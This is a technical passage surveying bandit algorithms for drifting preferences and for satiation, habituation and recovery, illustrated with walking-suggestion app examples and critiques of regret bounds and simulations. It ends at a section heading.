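$$V \leftarrow \gamma V + z_t z_t^\top + (1-\gamma)\lambda I, \qquad W \leftarrow \gamma^2 W + z_t z_t^\top + (1-\gamma^2)\lambda I,$$

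$$b \leftarrow \gamma b + r_t z_t, \qquad \hat\theta = V^{-1} b.$$

The terms with $\lambda$ keep the penalty on large weights at full strength while the data fade. The learner then picks the action with the highest value of

$$\langle \hat\theta, z \rangle + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} W V^{-1} z}.$$

The algorithm needs the second matrix, $W$, because the estimate depends on the weights $\gamma^k$ but its variance depends on their squares. If the app has not suggested a stretch for a while, the old evidence about stretches counts for less, their uncertainty margin grows, and the algorithm tries one again.

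Restarting is simpler still, because the learner runs ordinary LinUCB and discards all its data every $H$ rounds. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* proves that this has the same guarantee as windows and discounts. The drawback is that the learner has no data just after each restart, even if people's tastes haven't changed for months.

Change detection avoids needless restarts. The learner keeps checking whether recent rewards fit the model it estimated from earlier ones, and starts again only when the errors are too large to be noise. This suits sudden changes, but a slow drift may never produce a large enough error at any one time. The learner also gets no evidence about actions it has stopped taking.

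### A correction to the regret rate

Russac and colleagues originally reported regret of order $d^{2/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ measures how far the weights move. This matched the best possible rate in $\Delta$ and $T$. Later work, including *A Simple Approach* and *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020), found an error in the proof. The error concerns the bias from drift, the gap between the current weights and the blend of past weights the learner would estimate without noise. The proof bounded this gap by the recent change in the weights, plus a small term for much older data.

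A small example shows how that can fail. Let the features be "walking suggestion" and "wind". The app suggests a walk in calm weather, with features $(1, 0)$, and then in a slight breeze, with features $(1, 0.1)$. Between the two rounds, the true weight on walking falls from 1 to 0, and wind never matters. Without noise, the rewards are 1 and 0. The only weights that fit both rewards are 1 for walking and −10 for wind, which wrongly attribute the whole drop to the breeze. The estimate is off by about 10 even though the true weights changed by only 1.

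Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, report that after the correction the proven rate for methods of this kind is $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. With 18,000 rounds and a total variation of one, this rate gives about 1,550 instead of 690. The algorithm has not changed, and its actual regret may be well below the bound.

### What the learner must know in advance

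To get these rates, a designer has to set the window, discount or restart interval using $\Delta$, which nobody knows when an app launches. Three papers gradually removed such requirements.

Earlier contextual learners could reach the best rates by keeping a running weight for every policy on their list, which is impractical when the list is long. The method of Luo and colleagues needs only a routine that finds the best policy for a given set of data. It restarts when a statistical test indicates that the data have changed, for example when some policy does much better on recent data than the one in use. Reaching the best rates still requires knowing $S$ or $\Delta$, and the version that needs neither has a weaker guarantee.

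*A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement. A learner that has settled on walks can't detect that stretches have improved, but trying stretches constantly would lose too much reward. The paper's algorithm occasionally returns to one of its earlier, more exploratory ways of choosing and uses it for a random length of time. Short replays are enough to detect large changes, though smaller changes need longer replays.

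Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, works with any algorithm that has a UCB-style guarantee, including those for linear bandits and MDPs, so each type of problem no longer needs a new algorithm. It runs several copies of the chosen algorithm for different lengths of time and always follows the copy with the shortest scheduled run. Each copy's guarantee has to hold only while drift is small, which avoids the problem in the D-LinUCB proof.

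The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The papers define $\Delta$ slightly differently, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

| Method | Must know the amount of drift? | Rate in terms of $\Delta$ | With $T = 18{,}000$ and $\Delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-LinUCB, corrected | Yes | $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 1,550 |
| Luo and colleagues, tuned | Yes | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 690 |
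| Luo and colleagues, untuned | No | $\Delta^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ | 2,540 |
| Chen and colleagues | No | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 690 |
| Wei and Luo | No | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 690 |

MASTER's constants matter in practice. Gerogiannis (2024) proves in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's test for change does not trigger in any practical number of rounds, so the algorithm behaves much like one that restarts at random. Its regret bound also stays above the worst possible regret until the number of rounds is unreasonably large.

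The replay test of Chen and colleagues has a similar problem. With their published constants and 18,000 rounds, it restarts the learner for changed rewards only if some policy's estimated shortfall changes by more than 10,000, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. A practical version would need much smaller constants, and the proof would no longer hold for them. In simulations with sudden changes and no contexts, Gerogiannis found that learners using standard change-detection methods consistently beat MASTER and random restarts. For an app of ordinary size, I would therefore choose among these methods by simulation rather than by their rates.

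### Few ratings per person

In most of this theory, time is measured in rounds, but people's lives change over weeks and months. A discount of 0.99 gives past feedback a total weight of about 100 rounds, which is 20 weeks for someone who gives five ratings a week. If their tastes change suddenly, ratings from before the change still have 78% of the weight after five weeks and half of it after 14 weeks.

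A discount of 0.9 cuts the memory to about two weeks, but leaves very little data. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points and the person receives two kinds of message equally often, the standard error of the difference in mean rating is about 0.3 points with a discount of 0.99 and 0.9 points with a discount of 0.9. At 0.9, the learner would have trouble detecting even a one-point preference.

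Pooling provides more data, but the discount then has to be based on calendar time. The forty-user app has 200 rounds a day, so a discount of 0.99 per round would keep only half a day of everyone's feedback. If Ana, the harsh rater, went on holiday for a week, her own ratings would have about a millionth of their original weight when she returned. A memory of 20 days would require a discount of 0.99975. Even then, a pooled learner tracks only the drift that users share. If only Ana loses interest in walking, the other 39 users' ratings will hide the change.

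Another way to get more data is to share it between actions. In *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Loh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) assume that some actions' rewards rise and fall together, as demand for skis and snowboards does, so recent feedback on one helps to update the other. On Microsoft News data, their algorithm earned 12.4% more clicks than the alternatives. In an activity app, sharing feedback could help when all outdoor suggestions become less attractive in winter.

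### Cancelling a moving baseline

Sometimes the learner doesn't need to track the drift. People may walk less in a cold week whether or not the app sends a suggestion, while the extra steps from a suggestion stay about the same. Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, assume that

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_t, a_t] = g_t(x_t) + \mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq 0\}\,\langle \theta, z(x_t, a_t) \rangle,$$

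where action 0 means sending nothing. The baseline $g_t$ can change in any way from round to round, but the weights $\theta$ that describe the effect of a message must stay fixed.

The learner first picks the message it would send, then sends it with a known probability $p_t$ and otherwise stays silent. Let $A_t$ be 1 if it sends the message and 0 if it doesn't, and let $z_t$ be the features of the chosen message. Action-centring multiplies the reward by $A_t - p_t$. On average, this gives

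$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_t - p_t)\,r_t\big] = p_t(1-p_t)\big(g_t + \langle \theta, z_t \rangle\big) - (1-p_t)\,p_t\,g_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\langle \theta, z_t \rangle .$$

The baseline cancels in the average. Suppose the app sends a message with probability $p_t = 0.6$, and the message adds 50 steps. With a baseline of 200 steps, the product is $0.4 \times 250 = 100$ if the app sends the message and $-0.6 \times 200 = -120$ if it doesn't, for an average of 12. With a baseline of 1,000, the values are 420 and −600, and the average is still 12. Dividing by $p_t(1-p_t) = 0.24$ gives the 50-step effect in both cases.

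The learner finds the weights by solving

$$\Big(I + \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\, z_t z_t^\top\Big)\,\hat\theta = \sum_t (A_t - p_t)\, r_t\, z_t ,$$

and it chooses messages by Thompson sampling from a distribution around $\hat\theta$. The baseline cancels only on average, so a large baseline still adds noise. Subtracting a prediction of the baseline from $r_t$ reduces the noise. A bad prediction does no systematic harm, as long as the learner makes it before deciding whether to send.

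The method stops working as $p_t$ approaches zero or one. If the app always sends the message, $A_t - p_t$ is always zero and the equation contains no information. At $p_t = 0.99$, each round contributes about one twenty-fifth as much to the matrix as at 0.6. Greenewald and colleagues kept the probability between 0.2 and 0.8 in their tests. These limits permanently reduce the benefit the app can provide, since a message that always adds 50 steps will add only 40 on average if the app sends it 80% of the time. Their regret bound, of order $d^2\sqrt{T}$, does not count this loss because the comparison policy has the same limits.

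Action-centring also needs a reward that can be measured when the app sends nothing. A wristband counts steps whether or not the app sends a message, but nobody can rate a message they didn't receive. An app that collects scores could instead randomise between two messages. Ana's harsh scoring would then cancel out too, even if she only used the app at certain hours.

In simulations with a moving baseline, ordinary Thompson sampling's regret grew in proportion to time, while the action-centred version's regret grew much more slowly. Greenewald and colleagues also replayed records from the first HeartSteps trial and estimated that, compared with the trial's fixed randomisation, action-centring would have raised step counts by 3.9% and ordinary Thompson sampling by 1.6%. Replay can't show how people would have responded to a different rate of messages over several weeks, so these estimates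 are weak evidence about long-term use.

The assumption of a stable effect is also questionable in HeartSteps, where the effect of suggestions faded within weeks. Greenewald and colleagues tried to capture habituation by letting the effect depend on the number of messages in the past week. When they fitted this model to the trial data, the coefficient was positive, the opposite of what habituation would produce. They give no standard error, and the estimate conflicts with the later analysis that found a smaller effect at higher dosage.

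*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cancellation for farm trials. The feedback is the difference between a treated plot and a control plot at the same site, and the paper assumes that the average difference does not depend on conditions such as the season. Its tests use only synthetic data. An app can't both send a person a message and withhold it at the same moment, so it needs randomisation instead of a paired control.

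### Selective forgetting

Windows and discounts forget everything at the same rate. Someone who starts to prefer long answers from a chatbot probably still wants them to be accurate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a bandit that forgets only where its predictions have gone wrong. It uses a small neural network to predict how a user will rate each candidate answer, and adapts in two ways:

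1. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user and explores more for users with larger errors.
2. When an error is larger than that user's average, it raises its uncertainty about answers with similar features and leaves the rest of what it has learned alone.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 interactions in which the person had rated four answers and the scores differed clearly. After pretraining the network, they simulated drift by inverting all the ratings of some users, so that these users' favourite answers became their worst. The learner then went through the data ten times. The table shows average rewards at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 20 runs.

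| Method | 25% of users inverted | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Greedy, with continued learning | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| No learning after the change | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

With half the users inverted, sliding windows scored at most 0.560, discounting at most about 0.615, and restarts 0.621. With no drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy learner 0.684.

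These results are hard to apply to real users because the learner made ten passes over data with only about three interactions per person. It was given the same choices repeatedly, and the recorded ratings never changed in response. After a single pass, the greedy learner was ahead by 0.013 with a quarter of users inverted. With half inverted, PEARL scored 0.544, barely better than random choice. PEARL had a clear lead, of 0.047, only with three quarters inverted.

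The test also reverses all of a person's tastes, whereas the argument for selective forgetting is that most of them stay the same. In a gentler test, three quarters of users changed gradually over three passes, and selective forgetting added only 0.002 to the final score. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy put the regret bound at about 161,000 for 50,000 interactions, which guarantees nothing, because each interaction can add at most 1 to the regret.

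PEARL may also react to a bad mood as if it were drift. The latest error makes up 70% of a user's running average, so one unusual rating is enough to make the learner explore. This is sensible if tastes change suddenly and ratings are consistent, but users whose ratings vary with their mood would get a lot of unnecessary exploration.

### Correcting old rewards

Naghdi and Baheri (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits*, keep old feedback but adjust it. If scores for walking suggestions have been falling by 0.02 a day, a score of 7 from 30 days ago counts as 6.4 today. In the linear version, the learner estimates the trend $\hat\delta$ for each action from recent data and replaces an old reward $r_s$, observed in context $x_s$, with

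$$\hat r_{s \to t} = r_s + (t-s)\,\langle \hat\delta, x_s \rangle .$$

When preferences follow a trend, the learner gives older rewards less weight, because errors in the estimated trend grow with time. For seasonal drift, it instead reuses feedback from the same point in earlier cycles. If conditions alternate between a few recurring states, it stores what it learned in each state and reloads it when that state returns.

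In five simulated tests of 2,000 or 3,000 rounds, regret was 14% to 59% lower than with the best of four alternatives (ordinary Thompson sampling, a window, discounting and restarts). The reduction was smallest for steady linear drift (43.8 against 51.0) and largest for recurring states (57.6 against 140.6). In a separate test, keeping the same amount of old data without the correction raised regret from about 38 to 101, which was higher than with a window that used a fifth as much data.

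These tests used only simulated data, and they favour the method because each form of drift had a matching correction. The trend estimate used a window of 200 rounds, which is 40 weeks for someone who gives five ratings a week. People's responses may stop declining, as they seem to have done in HeartSteps, and extending the early trend would then wrongly predict that suggestions reduce walking.

### Tracking a change without knowing its cause

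Luo, Chen, Wei and their colleagues all assume that the environment fixes every round's reward distribution before the learner starts. Such a model can't represent changes in later rewards that the learner's actions cause.

If people tire of a daily walking suggestion, a good tracking method will follow the decline accurately but keep sending the suggestion as long as it still helps a little. Its dynamic regret is then zero, even if pausing the suggestion would have produced far more reward, because dynamic regret, like standard regret, takes the effects of the learner's past actions as given.

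The guarantees also mean less when the learner causes the drift, because $\Delta$ then depends on the learner's choices. In the two-item example, alternating between the items is the best policy, but it changes item A's expected reward by 0.6 every round. $\Delta$ therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Action-centring can account for some of the changes the learner causes, because its context may include the number of recent messages. But it still chooses the message with the best immediate effect, and it can miss later harm. If a message adds 50 steps now but annoys people into walking 100 fewer tomorrow, the loss becomes part of tomorrow's baseline, which cancels out of the estimate. The second HeartSteps trial used action-centring and had to account for such delayed effects separately.

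## Modelling satiation, habituation and recovery

A method that only tracks people's changing responses can't learn that a pause would restore those responses. To learn that, it needs a model in which rewards depend on what it showed people before. The two-item example is a simple model of this kind, in which item A earns 1 after B and 0.4 after another A, and B always earns 0.5.

If the context includes the last item, a learner that maximises only the next reward alternates between A and B, because B earns slightly more than a repeated A. Its average reward is 0.75.

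If A's repeat payoff is raised from 0.4 to 0.6, the same learner shows A forever and averages only 0.6. Showing B would earn 0.1 less now and 0.4 more on the next A, but the learner never shows B because the gain comes a round later. Looking two rounds ahead would be enough, since B followed by A earns 1.5 and two more A's earn 1.2.

Planning matters only when the repeat payoff is between 0.5 and 0.75. In that range, A still beats the alternative when repeated, but would do much better after a rest. Below 0.5, the extra context is enough, and above 0.75, repeating A is the best policy.

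The models below differ mainly in how they summarise the history.

| Model | What an item's reward depends on | Effect of a long rest |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting | How often the app has ever shown it | None |
| Recovering | Rounds since the app last showed it | Reward recovers |
| Blocking | Whether its waiting time has passed | Item becomes available again |
| Tallying | How often it appeared in the last $m$ rounds | Count resets |
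| Rebounding and ROGUE | A hidden level that exposure and rest change | Reward recovers gradually |

### Rewards that wear out with use

*Rotting Bandits* (2017) assumes that an item's expected reward never rises with repeated use. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student who has mastered a topic and gains less from further lessons on it.

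If the learner knows every item's decline curve, the greedy policy, which always picks the item with the highest immediate reward, is optimal. The total reward depends only on how often the learner uses each item, not on the order. Since each item's rewards can only fall, this policy collects the largest rewards available.

When the curves are unknown, old feedback overstates an item's current value, but recent feedback alone is noisy. The algorithm of Seznec and colleagues, FEWA, uses both:

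1. Compare the items' latest rewards, and drop any item that is worse than the best by more than noise could explain.
2. Compare the survivors' averages over their last two rewards, then their last three, and so on, with a smaller allowance for noise each time.
3. Stop when the window covers every reward from one of the survivors, and play that item.

FEWA's regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, about the same as for items whose rewards don't decline with use. However, its published allowances for noise are very cautious. If one person has been sent 450 messages with rewards between 0 and 1, the averages for two messages would have to differ by 0.78 before FEWA dropped the worse one, even with a window of 100 rewards for each.

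The greedy policy can fail if some rewards also decline with time. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves this for one item whose reward declines with use and another whose reward declines with time. Suppose a puzzle earns 1 for each of its first 50 showings, then nothing, while a holiday message earns 0.9 per showing until round 50, then nothing. Over 100 rounds, the greedy policy shows the puzzle first and earns 50, whereas showing the holiday message first and the puzzle afterwards earns 95.

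Rotting models assume that an item's reward never recovers, so they suit lessons and jokes better than walking suggestions or music. A learner built on one would never hold an item back for a while so that it could work again.

### Rewards that recover with time

In a recovering bandit, an item's reward is a function $f(\min\{z, z_{\max}\})$ of the number of rounds $z$ since the learner last used it. After $z_{\max}$ rounds, further rest makes no difference. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) argues that regret should compare the learner with the best sequence of choices over several future rounds, so that the comparison includes the benefit of waiting.

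Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, because with five comic series there are almost ten million possible sequences of ten comics. *NeurWIN* (2021) replaces the search with a neural network that scores each item based on its own state, and the learner plays the item with the highest score. After a few thousand training episodes, this method earned more reward than a simplified 20-step search that considered about a million sequences. No single user could supply thousands of episodes, so a designer would first need a realistic simulator of how people recover.

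In *Blocking Bandits*, Basu, Sen and colleagues (2019) make an item unavailable for a fixed number of rounds after each use. They show that finding the best schedule is computationally hard even when the rewards and waiting times are known. A greedy policy that always takes the best available item earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward in the long run. Their learning algorithm has regret of order $\log T$, but only against this greedy policy, so low regret doesn't guarantee a schedule close to the best. Atsidakou, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Blocking Bandits with Stochastic Delays*, extend the model to random waiting times and to choosing several items at once.

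People's enjoyment rarely switches off and on like this, but a designer can impose blocking as a rule, for example by never sending a walking suggestion twice within two days. The waiting time is then known exactly, so the learner has no recovery curve to estimate. However, the rule may suit some people badly.

### Counting recent exposures

A model could let the reward depend on the last $m$ actions in any way, but learning it can take time exponential in $m$. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example that works like a combination lock. One action earns a reward only if the previous $m-1$ actions match a secret sequence. With two actions and $m = 21$, there are about a million sequences to try.

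People presumably respond to repetition in fairly regular ways. Tallying bandits assume that an action's expected reward depends only on how many times it was chosen in the last $m$ rounds, including the present one. With three messages and $m = 10$, there are only 30 values to estimate. Reward can vary with the count in any way, so a message may improve with repetition before it becomes tiresome.

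Malik and colleagues measure regret against every possible sequence of actions. Their algorithm's regret is of order $mK\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{mKT}$.

However, the app can only learn how people respond to a tenth message in ten rounds by sending all ten. The model also ignores timing within the window, so five walking suggestions in a row followed by four rounds of rest count the same as five spread evenly over those nine rounds.

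### Rebounding bandits and a hidden level of satiation

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* avoids a fixed window by giving each item a satiation level that rises with exposure and fades with rest. For item $k$,

$$s_{k,t} = \gamma_k\,(s_{k,t-1} + u_{k,t-1}) + \text{noise}, \qquad r_{k,t} = b_k - \lambda_k s_{k,t}.$$

Here $u_{k,t-1}$ is 1 if the app showed the item in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The retention factor $\gamma_k$ is the share of satiation that remains after one round, $b_k$ is the reward without satiation, and $\lambda_k$ is the reward lost per unit of satiation. The table shows an item with $b = 3$ under two of the paper's parameter settings, without noise. The app shows the item four times and then rests it. Rewards in parentheses are what the item would have earned if shown.

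| Round | App shows it? | Satiation ($\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda=3$) | Reward | Satiation ($\gamma=0.8$, $\lambda=1.5$) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.95 | 0.07 |
| 5 | No | 0.94 | (0.19) | 2.36 | (−0.54) |
| 6 | No | 0.47 | (1.59) | 1.89 | (0.17) |
| 7 | No | 0.23 | (2.30) | 1.51 | (0.73) |
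| 8 | No | 0.12 | (2.65) | 1.21 | (1.19) |

Planning is more valuable when recovery is slow. Suppose the app can also show something that always earns 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, planning hardly matters, because the greedy policy ends up alternating and averages 1.50, while showing the satiating item every third round averages 1.52. With slower recovery, at $\gamma = 0.8$, the greedy policy shows the satiating item as soon as its reward exceeds 1 and averages only 1.09 in the long run. Showing it every fifth round averages 1.25, about 15% more.

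The paper proves that when all items have the same parameters, the greedy policy is optimal and cycles through the items in order, like the rotation in the comics experiment. When the parameters differ between items, the paper's algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, works in three stages.

It begins by showing each item many times in a row. Next, it estimates the parameters from the declines in reward. Write $y_j$ for the difference between an item's first reward and its $j$-th. The model implies that

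$$y_{j+1} = \gamma\, y_j + \lambda\gamma + \text{noise},$$

so an ordinary regression of each decline on the one before gives both parameters. In the left half of the table, the declines are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.5, so $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1.5/0.5 = 3$.

Finally, the learner finds the sequence with the highest predicted total reward over the next $w$ rounds, follows it, and plans again. With five items and 30 rounds, finding the best full sequence took 1,610 seconds. Plans of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and yielded about as much reward.

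The regret bound is of order $K^{1/2}T^{2/3}\log T$. Regret here compares the learner with the best sequence of actions over each block of $w$ rounds, starting from the satiation the learner has already caused. With $w = 1$, the benchmark is the best immediate reward, and with $w = T$ it is the best sequence for the whole study. Planning over short blocks takes less computation but leaves out some of the reward later lost to satiation.

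A more serious practical problem is that the estimation method takes an item's first reward as its exact base reward. If a good mood raises the first rating in the example from 3 to 4, the same regression gives $\gamma = 0.33$ and $\lambda = 7.4$. More repeats would not fix this, because the method measures every decline from that first rating. Even with unlimited further ratings and no other noise, the estimates would be about 0.39 and 6.1. For human ratings, a designer would do better to estimate the base reward together with the other parameters. The exploration stage also means showing people long runs of one item, which they should dislike if the model is right.

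### ROGUE bandits and the best message for today

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, propose a model for health messages and advertising. They call it ROGUE, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each action $a$ has its own state, which changes according to

$$x_{a,t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal X}\big(A_a x_{a,t} + B_a \pi_{a,t} + K_a\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_{a,t}] = g(\theta_a, x_{a,t}).$$

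Here $\pi_{a,t}$ is 1 if the learner takes the action and 0 otherwise, and the projection keeps the state within fixed limits. A negative $B_a$ produces habituation, while $A_a$ and $K_a$ govern recovery. The designer must know $A_a$, $B_a$ and $K_a$ in advance, unlike in a rebounding bandit. The learner estimates only the starting state and a constant $\theta_a$ for the part of the response that does not habituate. However, the model allows noise in the rewards themselves.

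The ROGUE-UCB algorithm fits these two unknowns by maximum likelihood. For each action, it finds the most favourable values that still fit the data reasonably well and uses them to predict the current reward. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, without planning ahead.

The next table follows two messages, P and Q, with the parameters from the researchers' first simulation. The chance of a positive response to each is

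$$P:\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.2+0.6x)}}, \qquad Q:\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.49+0.3x)}}.$$

P's state becomes $0.6x + 0.5$ after a rest, or $0.6x - 0.5$ after use. For Q, the values are $0.7x + 0.5$ and $0.7x - 0.7$. Both states stay between 0 and 1. The learner in the table knows everything and picks the better message for the current round.

| Round | P's state | P's chance | Q's state | Q's chance | Choice |
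|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.565 | 0.30 | 0.641 | Q |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.631 | 0 | 0.620 | P |
| 3 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.655 | Q |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.622 | 0 | 0.620 | P |
| 5 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.655 | Q |

From then on it alternates and averages 0.639. Sending Q twice and then P would average 0.646, because the extra rest raises P's chance to 0.664. Over the 20,000 rounds of the simulation, that would add about 150 positive responses.

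Mintz and colleagues prove that ROGUE-UCB's regret grows like $\log T$, but they count an action as a mistake only if another would have been better in that round. By this definition, the learner in the table makes no mistakes. The altered two-item example also fits the model, and a learner could show A forever in that example without any regret of this kind.

The constant in the bound may also be huge, because it grows as the smallest gap between the actions' expected rewards shrinks. *Recovering Bandits* points out that this gap can be very small, and in the table it is about 0.002 in every second round.

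In the simulation, ROGUE-UCB did much better than ordinary UCB, while sliding windows and discounting did worse than random choice. Both methods are designed for infrequent changes that the learner doesn't cause, but here every choice changes the next round's rewards.

For a second test, the researchers used data from a five-month trial of a weight-loss app for adults at risk of type 2 diabetes. They fitted the model to participants in the 30-person app group and simulated 1,000 daily messages for each. ROGUE-UCB produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next-best method.

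The simulated patients follow the model that the algorithm assumes, so the result is not a measured effect on people's walking. Everyone in the original app group also received the same message on the same day, so the data can't separate the effect of a message from that of good weather or a holiday.

### Keeping enough randomness to measure effects

A learner that personalises well may send some messages so rarely that researchers can't tell whether those messages work. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a Thompson sampling version of ROGUE and a minimum probability for every action. A "clipping" step raises any probability below the minimum and adjusts the others as little as possible.

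They prove regret of order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithms before clipping. The minimum probability depends on how precisely the trial must estimate each action's constant effect $\theta_a$:

$$p_{\min} \ge \frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{1+|A|}{\big|1-|A|\big|} + \frac{2\sigma^2 c^2}{N D^2 \Delta^2}\right].$$

$N$ is the number of people, $T$ is the number of decisions per person, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in $\theta$ that the trial should detect. $D$ converts $\theta$ into units of reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $c$ depends on the error rates the researchers will accept. The first term accounts for the extra uncertainty from not knowing each person's starting state.

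Recruiting more people reduces only the second term. With 90 decisions per person and $A = 0.5$, the first term requires a minimum probability of about 3% for each action. If the state changes slowly, with $A = 0.9$, the minimum rises to 21%. In a trial with three actions, the app could then choose the best one at most 58% of the time. The formula is conservative, as the researchers note, so a smaller minimum may work in practice.

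The researchers fitted their model to data from a trial that prompted office workers to stand up or move. In simulations of 1,000 decisions, their new algorithm produced nearly one more minute of standing per half-hour than the next-best method. They also say its rewards were close to those of the older ROGUE-UCB, so the extra minute is presumably relative to methods that ignore habituation.

In separate simulations, the clipped algorithms reached the required statistical power with less regret than uniform randomisation. The unclipped algorithms had less regret but too little power. The statistical test concerns $\theta_a$, but the full reward also depends on habituation, so a message could have a clearly positive $\theta_a$ and still do nothing for someone who has grown tired of it.

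### Separating the request from the response

A request to take a walk may be a burden even if the person ignores it. Actually walking may tire them further, or it may help them form a habit. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, separate these effects with one engagement level $x_t$ for each person:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b^\top u_t + c^\top d_t + w_t, \qquad P(\text{complies with request } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_t+\mu_i)}}.$$

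The vector $u_t$ records which request the app made, $d_t$ records whether the person complied, and $w_t$ is noise. The weights $b$ and $c$ can be positive or negative. $\mu_i$ describes how readily the person complies with request $i$.

Suppose a request lowers the next day's engagement by 0.5, complying raises it by 0.8, and $\mu_i = -0.5$. At an engagement level of 0, the person complies 38% of the time, so a request lowers engagement by 0.20 on average. At a level of 2, they comply 82% of the time, so a request raises it by 0.15 on average. A good policy might therefore leave a disengaged person alone for a few days and ask more of them later.

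Pulick and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-BOLD, does plan for this. It estimates the effects on engagement by regression and the compliance probabilities by maximum likelihood. It then adds a bonus for actions with uncertain effects and computes the best long-run policy for the resulting model. When it has collected enough new data, it updates the estimates and plans again. They prove that its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, measured against the best long-run policy from each state the person reaches.

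UCB-BOLD was tested on 100 synthetic patients, generated from data on 16 office workers who were each followed for up to four weeks. In the fitted model, requests generally lowered engagement and complying with them raised it. Each method made daily recommendations over two simulated years, and its regret was divided by that of random choice. Among the quarter of patients each method served worst, this ratio averaged 0.17 for UCB-BOLD, against 0.46 for the better of two general-purpose planning algorithms and 0.58 for a bandit that ignored the future.

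Planning made little difference for many other patients. In some settings, a simple policy was good enough for up to half of them, usually because one action was nearly always best for them.

The simulation gave the app an exact daily measure of each person's engagement, but the original trial never measured engagement. The researchers also built a daily model from hourly data and added a "motivating" action whose effects they chose themselves. They state that they did not use the data to test their model against alternatives, so the results show only how useful planning could be if people behave as the model assumes.

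### Choosing a model for real people

Several models can fit the same decline, so data from ordinary use may not be enough to tell which is right. Their predictions differ more after a rest. In the rebounding example with $\gamma = 0.8$, two rounds of rest after a single showing bring the reward back to 2.23. After four showings in a row, the same rest brings it back to only 0.73. A recovering bandit predicts the same reward in both cases because the time since the last showing is the same. Researchers could test this by randomising both how many times in a row people see an item and how long they rest from it.

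Most of these models also treat items as independent. Someone tired of walking suggestions may be just as tired of stretching suggestions from the same app, and switching would then give little relief. The engagement model of Pulick and colleagues includes shared fatigue, but it can't represent someone who is tired of only one message.

Repetition may affect people in different directions as well as at different speeds. Rotting and rebounding bandits assume that exposure never makes an item more enjoyable, although some people grow to like a song or a comic strip as it becomes familiar. Pooling everyone's data could hide such differences. If each repeat adds 0.3 points for half the users and subtracts 0.3 for the other half, the average effect is zero, and a learner that used the average would not rest an item for anyone. Estimating parameters for each user would solve this, but a new user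 may get bored before the app has enough data to do so.

The computation needed for planning seems a smaller obstacle, since short plans did nearly as well as full ones in the rebounding simulations. Estimating people's dynamics is harder, and the simulations provide little evidence of how well it would work, because they mostly simulate people with the same model that the learner assumes. A tougher test would simulate people with a different model from the learner's, or change their recovery speed halfway through.

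## Feedback that arrives late

Papers on bandits use the word "delayed" for two different problems. The first is late feedback, which breaks the assumption that feedback arrives before the next choice. Suppose the app sends Ana a walking suggestion on Tuesday and she doesn't rate it until Friday. Her rating is late, but it still describes Tuesday's message. The second problem is a delayed effect, which breaks the assumption that actions do not alter later rewards. This happens if Tuesday's message annoys Ana so much that she walks less on Wednesday, whatever the app sends that day.

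A learner can recover from late feedback by waiting long enough, because it eventually has the same data it would have had without the delay. Waiting doesn't help when the effect itself is delayed. If Tuesday's message causes someone to walk less on Wednesday, a bandit attributes the lost steps to Wednesday's message unless the designer makes it attribute them to Tuesday's.

### Responses that name their action

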